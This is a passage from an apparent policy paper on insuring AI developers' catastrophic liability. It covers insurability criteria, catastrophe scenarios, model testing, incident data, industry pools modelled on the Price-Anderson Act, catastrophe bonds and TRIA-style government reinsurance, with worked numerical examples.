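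Losses can also be correlated when the models have nothing in common. If an appeal court ruled that Section 230 did not protect chatbots, every developer's expected liability would rise at once. In the earlier example, cover cost $50m for a developer whose victims won after one accident in ten, and $500m for one whose victims always won. If a ruling raised the victims' success rate from one in ten to certainty for all developers, insurers would have a tenth of the premium they needed until they could reprice their policies. Unexpected changes in liability law helped bring the US market for general liability insurance close to collapse in the 1980s.

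Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products to find out which problems are new to insurers. They conclude that the clearest is dependence on a few underlying models, because one failure can cause losses at many insurers that all pass their risk to the same reinsurers. This conclusion is narrower and more useful than the common claim that AI is uninsurable, because an insurer can treat a chatbot's bad medical advice much as it treats a doctor's, as long as it separately limits its losses from thousands of chatbots giving the same advice.

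Insurers' exposure also depends on whom the law makes liable. If the 1,000 firms each bought cover, the shared fault would cost their insurers $3.2bn. Under a rule like Trout's, which lets victims claim only from the developer, a $1bn policy would limit the insurer's loss to $1bn, and the developer would owe the other $2.2bn.

### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, a Swiss actuary, set out nine criteria for deciding whether a risk is insurable, and insurers still use them. *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025), a Geneva Association report, applies them to the AI risks of ordinary businesses. The first five criteria in the table concern the losses, the next two the market, and the last two law and public policy.

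| Criterion | What it requires | What the Geneva Association found for generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | Losses happen by chance and are roughly predictable | Hard to judge, because nobody validates the systems' output systematically |
| Maximum possible loss | Insurers can bear the worst case | A failure in health care or finance could threaten insurers' solvency |
| Average loss | Moderate | High, for instance because of regulatory fines |
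| Loss frequency | High enough to estimate and to spread | Little data now, but probably enough in the medium term |
| Information asymmetry | The insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Insurers struggle to verify the risks and how firms manage them |
| Adequate premium | Covers the cost and remains affordable | Extra charges for uncertainty may price out small firms |
| Acceptable limits | High enough to be worth buying | Insurers may hesitate to offer high limits |
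| Public policy | Society accepts that the risk is insured | Harmful or biased output may reduce acceptance |
| Legal permissibility | The law allows the cover and is clear | Copyright, liability and AI rules are still changing |

The report grades each criterion as a minimal challenge, some challenge, or a violation of insurability under traditional models. The Association's summary names maximum possible loss, average loss and information asymmetry as the criteria that stand out. This fits the full report, where all the criteria marked red are actuarial. CSIS lists loss frequency instead of average loss among the outright failures, and gives the number of other criteria under strain as five in one place and six in another. The Association's summary is the better guide, since the full report predicts that losses will become frequent enough.

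Jia and colleagues call their grading subjective and intend it as a basis for discussion. It covers businesses that use AI, so a legislature should not simply apply it to the developers of large models. A policy limit caps the loss on each contract, so the remaining difficulty is the total loss across all the contracts that one fault could trigger. A high average loss is normal for cover that starts at $100m, as it is for satellites and nuclear reactors. Loss frequency is a bigger obstacle to insuring developers than to insuring the businesses in the report, because there are few developers and their worst accidents should be rare.

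The remaining failure is information asymmetry, which CSIS considers the most fundamental. The Association surveyed 600 people who help choose their companies' insurance, and those whose companies had suffered severe AI failures were more interested in buying cover. This suggests adverse selection, though the failures may simply have made them more aware of the danger. A duty to insure does not by itself help insurers recognize careful developers, so it would work better if it came with a right to inspect the models.

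### Scenarios and expert judgment

Property insurers faced a similar shortage of data on hurricanes, which rarely hit any one city directly. They now use catastrophe models, which simulate many thousands of possible years. A model generates storms, works out the wind speed at each insured building, estimates the damage and applies the terms of each policy. From the simulated losses and their probabilities, the insurer can estimate the loss it should expect to exceed once in 100 or 250 years.

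An equivalent for AI would begin with a set of imagined accidents. The table applies three of them to a policy that pays the part of a developer's liability between $100m and $1.1bn. All the probabilities and losses are invented.

| Scenario | Yearly chance | Total liability | Paid by the policy | Expected yearly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A companion chatbot's update contributes to 100 deaths | 0.4% | $500m | $400m | $1.6m |
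| A fault in medical advice injures patients at many hospitals | 0.2% | $900m | $800m | $1.6m |
| An attacker uses the model to shut down a power grid | 0.1% | $5bn | $1,000m | $1.0m |

The expected loss is $4.2m a year, but it would be $13.2m if the chance of the grid attack were 1 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Storm modellers can use a century of weather records and the physics of wind to reduce this kind of uncertainty, but people modelling AI accidents have much less to work with. The insurer would still find it useful to know which assumption matters most and how many of its policies each scenario would affect.

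Work on such models has begun. *What AI Means for Insurance Risk*, from the catastrophe-modeling company CyberCube, announces a framework with six families of AI events. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls for scenarios that state the size of a 1-in-100 and a 1-in-250 loss and how the loss would spread between policies. It also says that nobody systematically tracks how many AI agents depend on the same models, cloud companies and tools. Without that information, insurers can describe a failure at one developer but cannot calculate their total losses from it.

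When loss data are scarce, insurers have to rely on experts to estimate probabilities. In the 1970s, insurers of US nuclear plants estimated about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, while a government report of the time put the figure at one per 20,000. With 100 reactors running, the insurers' estimate implies an incident every four years, and the government's implies one every 200 years. A later study found that the insurers had the right order of magnitude. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* attributes their accuracy partly to their engineers and on-site inspections.

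The case shows that people with money at stake can estimate a new risk better than officials. But nobody can yet trace a language model's failures the way nuclear engineers could trace how a pump or valve failure might lead to a damaged core. Nobody could tell which estimate was right until the incidents had happened, either. For AI, an insurer could ask several specialists separately for their estimates and give more weight to the specialists who do well on similar questions with known answers.

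### Testing the model

Testing a model gives the insurer evidence about the system it will cover, whereas past claims may concern systems that developers have since replaced. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends two kinds of test for pricing. Performance evaluations run the model on realistic tasks and count its mistakes, which helps estimate the frequency of losses. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, helps estimate their severity by showing the worst the testers can make it do. Munich Re already bases the price of its AI cover on a model's measured error rate.

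An error rate is easiest to interpret for a model with one job, such as screening mortgage applications. A general language model has a different error rate for every task, and the insurer cares most about failures too rare to appear in a test. If testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures, they can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. After a million trials without a failure, the rate could still be about three per million, or 30,000 failures a year for a model that handles 10bn conversations annually. Showing with the same confidence that there will be fewer than ten a year would take about 3bn trials without a failure.

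Tests can help an insurer price common mistakes and compare two developers' safeguards. They are much less useful for estimating the chance of a catastrophe, although red teaming can establish whether a particular catastrophe is possible. If testers cannot get a model to give useful help with an attack on a power grid, the insurer has a reason to lower its estimate of that scenario's probability, but only until someone finds a better way to get that help from the model.

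Gallagher Re, a reinsurance broker, doubts that benchmarks are fit for pricing at all, as Rosanes (2026) reports in *Insurers cannot price what they cannot evaluate, Gallagher Re warns*. Benchmarks are the standard sets of questions that developers use to compare models. They measure what a model can do under controlled conditions, but insurers need to know how often it fails and whether many customers' systems would fail together. Developers also train models with the benchmarks in mind, which inflates the scores and may make the models more alike. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* largely agrees, calling benchmarks blunt instruments that are more useful for sorting applicants than for setting one applicant's price.

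Gallagher Re's second objection is harder to answer. Ed Pocock, its head of cyber security, says that "if a model cannot be independently evaluated, it cannot be meaningfully priced." Without that evaluation, insurers would charge extra for uncertainty or treat a developer's size and reputation as evidence of safety. Anthropic, for example, first released its Mythos model, which can find and exploit unknown software flaws, only to a vetted group of partners. Restricting access makes sense for public safety, but it could make the models with the greatest capacity for harm the hardest to price accurately.

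Gallagher Re arranges reinsurance, so it gains if developers open their models to the insurance market, but its case for access still holds for a compulsory scheme. The statute could require a developer to let a few testers, acting for its insurers under strict security, examine a restricted model before the developer uses it. Without that access, the insurers would have to rely on the developer's own account of the risk.

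### Incident reports and the price formula

Reports of accidents and near misses are the closest substitute for claims. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of use. Between 2023 and 2025, incidents roughly doubled each year while use grew about four and a half times a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80 percent. The company says its data are too noisy and cover too short a period for strong conclusions. It also sells AI insurance, so it benefits if the technology looks insurable. Even if the trend is real, a policy priced on the developer's revenue could lose money because total incidents are still rising.

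Public databases rarely record what an incident cost, and many lawsuits end in private settlements. Insurers know the cost of their own claims but tend to keep the data private to gain an advantage over competitors. US law lets them pool claims data, but cyber insurers did not set up a shared company to do so, CyberAcuView, until 2021.

Government reporting rules could fill part of the gap. Illinois requires incident reports within 72 hours, which gives officials an early warning. But a developer cannot know that soon what its victims will win in court, so the reports will improve estimates of frequency long before they improve estimates of severity. California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days and provides for anonymized public summaries from 2027. The EU AI Act also requires reports of serious incidents, but much of that information will go only to regulators. A law that makes insurance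 compulsory should let insurers see the reports in confidence and require developers to add the cost of each incident once they know it.

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* combines these sources in a schematic formula:

*premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)*

Exposure means the amount of use, ideally counted directly, as some motor insurers record the miles a customer drives. The system factor adjusts for safeguards, the sector factor for the kind of work the model does, and the accumulation factor for correlated losses. Suppose a model handles 10bn conversations a year, one in a billion leads to a successful claim, and the average claim is $5m. The expected loss is $50m. Multiplying by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for heavy medical use and 2 for accumulation gives $120m. If profit is 10 percent of the premium, the premium is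 about $133m.

If an insurer multiplies the factors, a developer that halves its ordinary claims halves its whole premium, including the charge for a fault that injures thousands of people at once, although that danger may not have changed. An insurer of large developers should therefore estimate ordinary claims and catastrophes separately and add the results, as the formula with *E* and *C* allows.

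The paper also concludes that correlated AI losses are currently low or that insurers can manage them by excluding failures of the underlying model. That exclusion is reasonable in a shop's policy, but compulsory cover for developers is meant to insure those failures, so the developer's insurer could not exclude them and would have to charge for them.

### How the price of a $1bn layer depends on a guess

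Suppose a developer needs $1bn of cover and, for simplicity, that any accident large enough to trigger the policy uses up all of it. The table shows the yearly premium before expenses for four estimates of the accident's probability. In the third column, the insurer also covers many unrelated risks, so $200m of capital is enough to support the policy. In the last column, investors set aside the whole $1bn. Both columns assume capital costs 10 percent a year.

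| Assumed yearly chance | Expected loss | Premium with $200m of capital | Premium with $1bn of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1m | $21m | $101m |
| 0.5% | $5m | $25m | $105m |
| 1% | $10m | $30m | $110m |
| 2% | $20m | $40m | $120m |

The expected loss rises twentyfold from the first row to the last, but the premium only doubles in the third column and rises by about a fifth in the fourth. For a rare accident, the price depends more on the capital behind the policy than on the disputed probability of the accident. Yields on catastrophe bonds, whose investors do put up the whole amount, are one check on the cost of that capital.

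The probability still matters for incentives, because a safer developer saves only on the part of the premium that depends on safety. A precaution that cuts the chance from 2 percent to 1 percent saves the developer $10m a year in both columns. But if the insurer cannot verify the precaution and charges every developer as if its risk were 2 percent, one whose true risk is 0.1 percent pays $19m a year too much. This overpayment is the practical cost of the uncertainty that Gallagher Re describes.

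How an insurer combines expert opinions can also change the price. If half the experts put the chance of a loss at 0.1 percent and half at 2 percent, the ordinary average is 1.05 percent and the expected loss is $10.5m. The geometric average, which is the square root of the product of the two figures, is about 0.45 percent, and the expected loss is $4.5m. The ordinary average is safer for a premium, because it gives the expected payout if each group is equally likely to be right. Insurers should state which average they use, since a regulator comparing two quotations might otherwise mistake a difference in arithmetic for a difference in the developers' safety.

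If investors set aside the full $50bn for the policy in the earlier example and charged 10 percent a year for it, the premium before expenses would rise from $500m to $5.5bn a year, more than half of the developer's $10bn in assets. The $200m precaution would still save the developer $250m in premium, so it would still have reason to take the precaution. But it could not afford to release a system that earned $2bn a year, even though running that system with the precaution would cost society only about $700m a year. If the investors spread their money so widely that $10bn of capital was enough, the premium would fall to $1.5bn and the developer would release the system.

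## Spreading large losses among developers and investors

Most of the $5.5bn yearly premium for the developer's $50bn policy would pay investors to keep money ready for an accident that will probably not happen. A scheme can cut that cost by dividing the cover into layers, with insurers taking the lowest, developers agreeing to share the next, and investors adding money through bonds.

### How a loss passes through the layers

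Suppose a developer has a private policy that pays the first $500m of a loss and belongs to an industry pool that pays the next $20bn. The pool owes nothing unless the loss exceeds $500m.

| Total loss | Private policy pays | Pool pays | Left above the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2bn | $500m | $1.5bn | $0 |
| $30bn | $500m | $20bn | $9.5bn |
| $100bn | $500m | $20bn | $79.5bn |

The developer owes any losses above the pool's limit. If it cannot pay them, victims will not receive full compensation unless the government has agreed to cover the rest.

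Funding an upper layer in advance costs far more than the payouts expected from it. In the earlier heavy-tailed example, where a developer's loss passes $100m about once a century, it would exceed $500m about once in 500 years and would use up the pool about once in 20,000 years. The pool's expected payout would be roughly $3.7m a year for each developer, or $19m for five of them. If investors set aside the whole $20bn and charged 10 percent a year for it, the cost would be $2bn a year. A pool whose members pay only after an accident avoids nearly all of that cost, but it works only if the members can find the money when the accident comes.

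### The Price-Anderson Act

US reactor operators have shared losses in this way since the 1970s. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, electric utilities were unwilling to build reactors without a limit on what an accident could cost them, and insurers would sell only $60m of cover. Congress required operators to buy that cover, promised up to $500m of government money above it, and capped liability at the total, $560m. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes what happened next.

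An amendment in 1975 began to replace the government's money with the industry's. Every operator of a large reactor had to promise to pay a retrospective premium, due only if an accident at any large reactor cost more than the private insurance covered. The premium was at first capped at $5m per reactor. As insurers sold more cover and new reactors opened, the government's share shrank. It disappeared in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor.

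The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) gives the current amounts for one accident at a large reactor.

| Layer | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | The private insurers of the site | $500m |
| Secondary | All 95 reactors in the pool, up to $158m each | $15.0bn |
| 5 percent surcharge | The same reactors, up to $7.9m each | About $750m |
| Total, which is also the cap on liability | | About $16.3bn |

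Congress would decide whether to pay anything above the cap. In return for the cap, operators accept all liability for nuclear damage to the public and give up most of their legal defenses after a severe release of radiation. Ordinary property and liability policies exclude nuclear accidents, so an insurer of thousands of homes near a reactor does not face claims on those policies for the accident.

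American Nuclear Insurers, a group of insurance companies that pool their capacity, sells the primary layer of liability cover for US nuclear reactors. Sites with one reactor paid an average of about $1.1m for it in 2025, or 0.2 percent of the $500m limit, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. AI developers would probably not get a similar rate, because the nuclear insurers have six decades of records. Between 1957 and 2018 they paid about $522m for claims and expenses on 243 alleged incidents.

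The secondary layer costs operators almost nothing until an accident happens. Even then, the law limits each reactor's payments to $24.7m a year, or about $2.3bn for the industry, to protect the operators' finances. Collecting the full $158m per reactor would take more than six years. A federal court must also approve a plan for which claims to pay first before payments pass 15 percent of the total. A pool for AI developers could face the same delay unless it borrowed against its members' promised payments.

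The largest test so far came in March 1979, when a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The NRC says that private insurers had $140m available (Arceneaux and colleagues give $160m). The insurers advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and repaid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families. They later settled a class action over economic losses, and the last lawsuit ended in 2003. The insurers spent about $71m in total, $42m on claimants and $29m on expenses.

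The primary layer was large enough to cover the claims from Three Mile Island, so no operator had to pay a retrospective premium, and none has had to since. The accident is therefore good evidence that insurers can pay quickly after a moderate accident, but not that operators would pay $158m for each of 95 reactors. Public liability insurance did not cover cleaning up the damaged reactor, which cost about $973m, and the NRC afterwards required operators to insure that kind of cost separately.

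Damages from Japan's Fukushima accident of 2011 would have exceeded the liability limit of the American scheme. Media reports cited by the Congressional Research Service put damages to the public at more than $90bn. An equivalent accident in the United States would have a limit of $47.8bn, because it would involve three reactors and operators would owe a separate retrospective premium for each.

### Versions for AI developers

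Proposals to adapt this structure to AI differ on what the pool should pay for. *Reinsuring AI* (Stetler, 2025) proposes compulsory private insurance, an industry-run pool, and federal reinsurance for extreme losses. Its pool would absorb "recurring, non-catastrophic losses", whereas the nuclear pool pays only after a rare accident that is too large for insurers to cover.

Private insurers handle recurring losses best, because these happen often enough to price. If Stetler's pool paid only for recurring losses, the government would bear $29.5bn of the $30bn loss in the example instead of $9.5bn. His version makes more sense if insurers keep adding AI exclusions and leave developers without cover even for moderate claims.

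Friedman starts from a different precedent, the guaranty associations in US states, through which the surviving insurers in a state pay the policyholders of one that fails. Under his "shared residual liability", if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay for all of it, the other developers would have to pay the rest. Each one's share would depend on its riskiness, which a formula would estimate from figures such as training compute, the number of model parameters and AI revenue.

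The responsible developer would normally have to run out of money before the others owed anything. This gives it a stronger incentive to take precautions than an equal split of the loss would. In the earlier case of an $8bn accident, halving the 1 percent yearly chance was worth $40m a year to an uninsured developer with $10bn in assets. If a private policy paid the first $500m and a pool of five members split the other $7.5bn equally, the developer would pay only $1.5bn, and the same precaution would save it $7.5m a year, apart from any discount on its private premium. Under Friedman's rule, the developer would pay the whole $7.5bn itself because it could afford to.

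Friedman worries that bankrupting a developer could do harm, for example if it were close to an important safety discovery or if a less careful company bought its assets. He suggests several alternatives, including a fixed sum above which other developers start to pay, and an official who decides case by case. An official with that power would face intense lobbying from a failing developer and its investors. His suggestion to treat the other developers' payments as a loan seems better, because the responsible company could survive and still bear the cost over time.

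Trout would leave developers to organize the pool themselves. He proposes requiring them to hold high limits for specific catastrophic risks, and not counting cover from a captive, an insurer the developer owns, because the developer would still bear its own losses. Since no insurer sells such limits, developers would need to form a mutual or a joint underwriting association, in which several insurers issue policies together and share the losses. But developers could instead ask the regulator to waive the requirement, so a statute might specify what happens if they have not formed a pool by a set date.

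*Underwriting the Agent Economy* sketches a tower for AI catastrophes in which private insurers, a mutual, catastrophe bonds and a government would each bear part of the loss. It does not propose a size for any layer and describes the proportions in its diagram as illustrative. Its figures of about $500m and $13bn are estimates for the nuclear scheme. It estimates that losses in the low tens of billions of dollars would strain private insurers without exceeding their capacity, and that larger losses would be practically uninsurable without government backing. That estimate is for the whole market, and a single developer can buy far less cover. The $20bn pool in the example is therefore an assumption about what developers might agree to, and it has no precedent.

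All these schemes depend on a court finding somebody liable. Reddy notes that investigators can usually trace harm from a failed reactor, whereas a model's contribution to a biological attack might pass through several people and steps. If the developer's lawyers could persuade a court that the model did not legally cause the harm, even a large pool would pay nothing.

### What five members would owe

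Reti and Weil expect five developers (Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI) to take part in a bond scheme, and a pool would probably have about the same number of members. If five members share the pool's $1.5bn payment after the $2bn loss, each owes $300m. After the $30bn or $100bn loss, the pool pays $20bn and each member owes $4bn. With 95 members, each would owe $211m of that $20bn.

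The table applies these sums to five invented developers. D is the developer from the earlier examples, and its model caused the accident.

| Member | Money it could raise within a year | Owes after the $2bn loss | Owes after either larger loss | Could it pay the larger sum? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, part of a profitable technology group | $80bn | $300m | $4bn | Yes |
| B, part of another such group | $50bn | $300m | $4bn | Yes |
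| C, a large start-up | $15bn | $300m | $4bn | Yes, if investors stay willing |
| D, which caused the accident | $10bn | $300m | $4bn | Yes, with $6bn left for claims above the pool |
| E, a small start-up | $2bn | $300m | $4bn | Half of it |

Every member can pay after the $2bn loss. After the $30bn loss, one member fails and the pool collects $18bn instead of $20bn. With the private policy and D's remaining $6bn, victims receive $24.5bn, more than double the $10.5bn they would have received without a pool. Victims of the $100bn loss would also receive $24.5bn, about a quarter of what they were owed.

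Judging by the earlier figures, Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic could probably afford $4bn. It is less clear that start-ups could, because much of their money comes from investors who might refuse to put in more after an accident.

If that happens in the example, C can raise only $1bn, E can raise nothing, and D's other creditors take what it has. The pool then collects $9bn from A, B and C, less than half of what its members' promises were worth before the accident it must cover.

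*Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a catastrophic AI failure could set off a sharp fall in the stock market. It cites an estimate that companies connected to AI have produced about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since ChatGPT appeared. Utilities are safer debtors than AI developers because people keep buying electricity after an accident, but an accident can still hurt their finances. By May 2012, after the Fukushima accident, Japan had shut down all its reactors, and their operators had to buy expensive fuel to replace the lost power.

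Several developers could also cause accidents at the same time. If attackers found one trick that worked on three companies' models, the pool might owe three payments, and each member's share would rise from $4bn to $12bn. A statute would have to specify whether the pool's limit applies to each accident, as in the nuclear scheme, or to each year.

A small pool is also sensitive to departures. The number of operating US reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, which reduced the nuclear pool by about a seventh. If one of five developers left, the others' shares would each rise from $4bn to $5bn, or the pool would shrink by a fifth. A closed reactor at San Onofre in California is still in the nuclear pool. A similar rule for AI could keep a developer in the pool for as long as anyone uses its models.

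Another problem with Friedman's formula is that the riskiest members may be the least able to pay. The open-weight developer in the earlier comparison earned $2m a year from a model as capable as the large developer's. A share that reflected its riskiness would bankrupt it and still leave the pool short. The pool could instead charge members a yearly fee according to risk, and divide the bill after an accident according to ability to pay. Rich members would dislike this, but it would give them a strong reason to insist that poorer members take precautions.

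### Whether rivals would police each other

The $200m precaution against a $100bn accident saves D only $50m a year, so D would take it if others contributed $150m. The other members of the pool might do so, since they would share the cost of the accident.

With a $20bn pool and equal shares, the other four would owe $16bn in total. Halving the 1 percent chance of the accident would save them $80m a year, so they would not contribute $150m to the precaution. Under Friedman's rule, they would owe the full $90bn that D could not pay, ignoring insurance and assuming they had the money. The precaution would then save them $450m a year, or $112.5m each. Any two of them would gain by sharing the $150m, but none would gain by paying it alone.

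A small pool has an advantage because five companies can negotiate more easily than 95. But Friedman's rule would make a careful developer liable for $22.5bn after a rival's mistake, which could ruin it. Limiting each member's share removes that danger, along with much of each member's reason to monitor the others. A legislature has to weigh these two risks when it sets the limit, and a limit that every member could comfortably bear is probably too low to make any of them actively inspect the others.

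Reddy argues that retrospective premiums gave nuclear operators a stake in each other's safety, and cites the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which operators examine one another's plants. But the institute was founded in late 1979, several years after the premiums were introduced and a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident threatened the whole industry's reputation and was probably a stronger reason for founding the institute than the premiums were.

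Utilities also had less to lose by letting one another inspect them, because most of them then sold electricity in separate territories. AI developers compete for the same customers and researchers. A rival's engineer who inspected a model's safeguards might learn how the model works, and a company might exaggerate a competitor's faults or overlook them in the hope of being treated as leniently. The pool could instead employ its own inspectors and give members only the conclusions.

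Competition law is another obstacle, since an agreement among rivals to delay a dangerous release would also restrict supply. Friedman thinks US courts would probably allow genuine safety agreements, but suggests that the statute include an explicit exemption. The exemption should cover safety information and precautions, but not prices or release dates in general.

### Paying some of the money in advance

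A mutual can collect money from its members before an accident. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* recommends a not-for-profit mutual owned by the leading developers. Ordinary insurers and reinsurers would supply expertise but not most of the money. The paper argues that mutuals have the best record of combining private safety rules with lasting financial protection, partly because members can jointly pay for safety research that none would fund alone.

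The paper's example is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which reactor operators own. It is now the only company that sells them the on-site cover the NRC requires, at least $1.06bn for each site. But that insurance pays for the operators' own clean-up costs, so its record is little evidence of whether members would keep paying third-party claims after a rival's accident. Friedman gives a closer parallel, the mutuals of large US law firms. These firms compete with each other and could buy liability cover elsewhere, yet many choose to insure one another. Their claims are much smaller than those an AI catastrophe would cause, however, and one firm's bad advice does not usually cause losses at the others.

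Advance payment would protect victims against members that later run out of money, but it is slow and expensive. If five members each paid $400m a year, the mutual would have $6bn after three years and $20bn after ten, ignoring interest. Keeping $20bn in the fund would then cost members about $2bn a year if their money could have earned 10 percentage points more elsewhere.

Holding $2bn in cash and accepting members' promises for the other $18bn would cost a tenth as much. The mutual could then pay its $1.5bn share of the $2bn loss immediately. After a larger accident, it could use the cash to pay the first victims while members raised the rest. The regulator could also require weaker members to back their promises with a bank's letter of credit. This would have shown before the accident that E could not pay.

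### How a catastrophe bond works

Investors outside the AI industry can supply money that does not depend on the developers' survival. A catastrophe bond is a bond whose investors lose their principal if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers have used such bonds for decades to cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Reti and Weil propose a version for AI, which would work as follows for a $500m bond:

1. The developer creates a separate company, known as a special purpose vehicle, to issue the bond.
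2. Investors pay $500m for the bond, and the vehicle puts this collateral into safe assets such as short-term government debt.
3. Each year the developer pays a coupon, which is equivalent to an insurance premium, and the vehicle passes it to the investors.
4. If the event defined in the contract (the trigger) happens, the vehicle releases some or all of the $500m for claims, and the investors lose that amount.
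5. If the bond reaches the end of its term without such an event, the investors get their $500m back.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose an average of 2 percent of their money a year. They add four to six times that figure as a reward for bearing an unfamiliar risk, giving a coupon of 10 to 14 percent. Bond traders usually include the expected loss in the multiple, which would make the coupon 8 to 12 percent. At 10 to 14 percent, the $500m bond would cost $50m to $70m a year, whereas a one-reactor nuclear site pays about $1.1m for the same amount of cover.

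One estimate of the market for AI catastrophe bonds is based on what developers might spend. If five developers each paid $10m a year, the $50m total would support about $350m to $500m of collateral. This figure is meant as a floor, and the same source suggests that the market could reach $3bn to $5bn within years, especially if regulators made the bonds compulsory. Experience in cyber insurance suggests caution, since catastrophe bonds supply only about 0.5 percent of cover there, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Funding the whole $20bn pool with bonds at a 12 percent coupon would cost $2.4bn a year.

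Reti and Weil also want the bonds to reward safety. An independent "Catastrophic Risk Index" would rate each developer's precautions, and developers with worse ratings would pay a higher coupon. The effect would be small at first. If a developer's share of the bond is $100m and a better rating cuts its coupon from 14 to 10 percent, it saves $4m a year. The same cut would have to apply to $5bn of bonds to cover the $200m precaution.

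### When the bond pays

A hurricane bond can define a disaster by wind speed, for example, but there is no obvious equivalent for AI. Reti and Weil describe three kinds of trigger. The table applies them to two events: a chatbot update that contributes to 100 deaths and leads to $500m of damages, and a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

| Trigger | When the vehicle releases the money | Chatbot deaths | Break-in |
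|---|---|---|---|
| Court award | Damages against the developer pass a set amount | Pays, perhaps years later | Probably pays nothing, because damages are small |
| Measured event ("parametric") | An instrument or log records a defined event, such as an AI system gaining access to resources above a threshold | Pays nothing | May pay in full |
| Industry index | Total losses from AI, at all developers, pass a set amount | Pays only if the industry's total is high enough | Probably pays nothing |

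If the bond pays on a court award, the payment matches what the developer owes, but claimants may wait for years. If it pays on a measured event, payment can be quick, but the bond may pay nothing when there is harm, or release $500m when hardly anyone has suffered a loss. The developer would also own most of the logs that record the event, so investors would want somebody independent to keep a copy. Tying payment to an industry index avoids arguments over which company caused a loss, but, as Reti and Weil acknowledge, a developer's own precautions then have less effect on whether the bond pays.

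Compulsory liability cover has to pay what the developer legally owes, so the court award has to decide who receives the money. Reti and Weil suggest that a measured event might still move the collateral into escrow until a court confirmed liability. Catastrophe bonds typically last about three years, while the Three Mile Island lawsuits lasted more than twenty, so without escrow the investors could get their money back before the victims had won.

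Investors cannot refuse to pay after a disaster, because the vehicle already holds their money. In this respect a bond is safer than a rival developer's promise, but the collateral can still fail. In 2008 several catastrophe bonds got into difficulty when the investment bank Lehman Brothers, which had guaranteed the return on their collateral, went bankrupt. Holding the collateral in government debt reduces that danger. A bond also covers losses only up to its face value and only until it expires, so after one disaster the developer would have to find new investors when they were most frightened.

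Investors also have a reason to be reluctant to buy AI catastrophe bonds, because an AI disaster would probably cut the value of AI companies at the same time as it wiped out the bonds. Hurricane bonds help investors to diversify because hurricanes rarely affect share prices. Reti and Weil reply that investors could buy the AI bonds and bet against technology shares, but that hedge costs money, and investors would expect a higher coupon to pay for it.

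If nobody bought the bonds at a plausible price, Reti and Weil would take this as a sign that the risk is greater than developers or regulators assume, but it could equally mean that investors did not understand the product. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* points out that developers know far more about their models than investors do, and that issuing a bond still requires a costly assessment of the risk. A failed sale is therefore weak evidence about safety, and the value of a successful sale as evidence depends on how good the assessment was.

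The first bonds, if they are the size Reti and Weil expect, would be most useful just above the private policy. A $500m bond there would reduce each pool member's share of the $2bn loss from $300m to $200m. After the $30bn loss, it would reduce the amount left above the pool from $9.5bn to $9bn.

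## Adding a government reinsurer

In the example, the private policy and the pool cover $20.5bn of the losses from the $100bn accident, leaving $79.5bn. The developer has about $6bn left, so unless a government pays, victims will go without most of the remainder. The United States and Britain have promised to cover losses from terrorist attacks that are too large for private insurers. Such a promise is called a backstop, and a government that reimburses insurers under one acts as their reinsurer.

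### Why governments take the top layer

Private investors who guarantee $79.5bn must have the money ready. At the 10 percent a year used earlier, this would cost $7.95bn annually even if the accident never happened. A government can borrow the money after the accident, usually at a much lower rate. It can also pass a law that makes an industry repay it. The *2026 TRIP Effectiveness Report*, submitted to the US Treasury by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treats this power as a main reason for a federal backstop.

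Governments have usually stepped in after insurers stopped offering cover. Reinsurers and insurers abandoned terrorism cover after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and lenders were reluctant to finance buildings without it. Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002 (TRIA). Britain had set up a similar scheme, Pool Re, in 1993, after reinsurers withdrew because of IRA bombs in the City of London.

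Even without a backstop, a government may end up paying, because few politicians would refuse to help thousands of injured people. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) count avoiding improvised bailouts among the benefits of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA). If a legislature sets the terms beforehand, it can charge for the backstop and make private companies bear the first losses.

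### How TRIA divides a loss

TRIA covers most commercial property and liability insurance. According to InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026), insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers don't have to buy it. The trigger and the federal share in the table come from Hermann's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited*.

| Term | Current rule |
|---|---|
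| Certification | The Treasury secretary certifies an attack as terrorism, and its insured losses must exceed $5m |
| Trigger | Treasury pays only if the industry's losses from certified attacks exceed $200m in a year |
| Deductible | Each insurer first pays claims equal to 20 percent of its previous year's premiums for the covered kinds of insurance |
| Federal share | Treasury pays 80 percent of the insurer's losses above the deductible |
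| Cap | Insurers and Treasury owe nothing for losses above $100bn in a year |
| Recoupment | Treasury recovers some or all of its spending through a surcharge on commercial insurance policies |

Suppose an insurer collected $1bn of premiums last year and now faces $700m of claims from an attack. It pays the first $200m and a fifth of the other $500m, a total of $300m. Treasury pays the remaining $400m. If no other insurer has losses, Treasury must then collect 140 percent of its outlay, or $560m, from commercial policyholders nationwide, including those that never bought terrorism cover.

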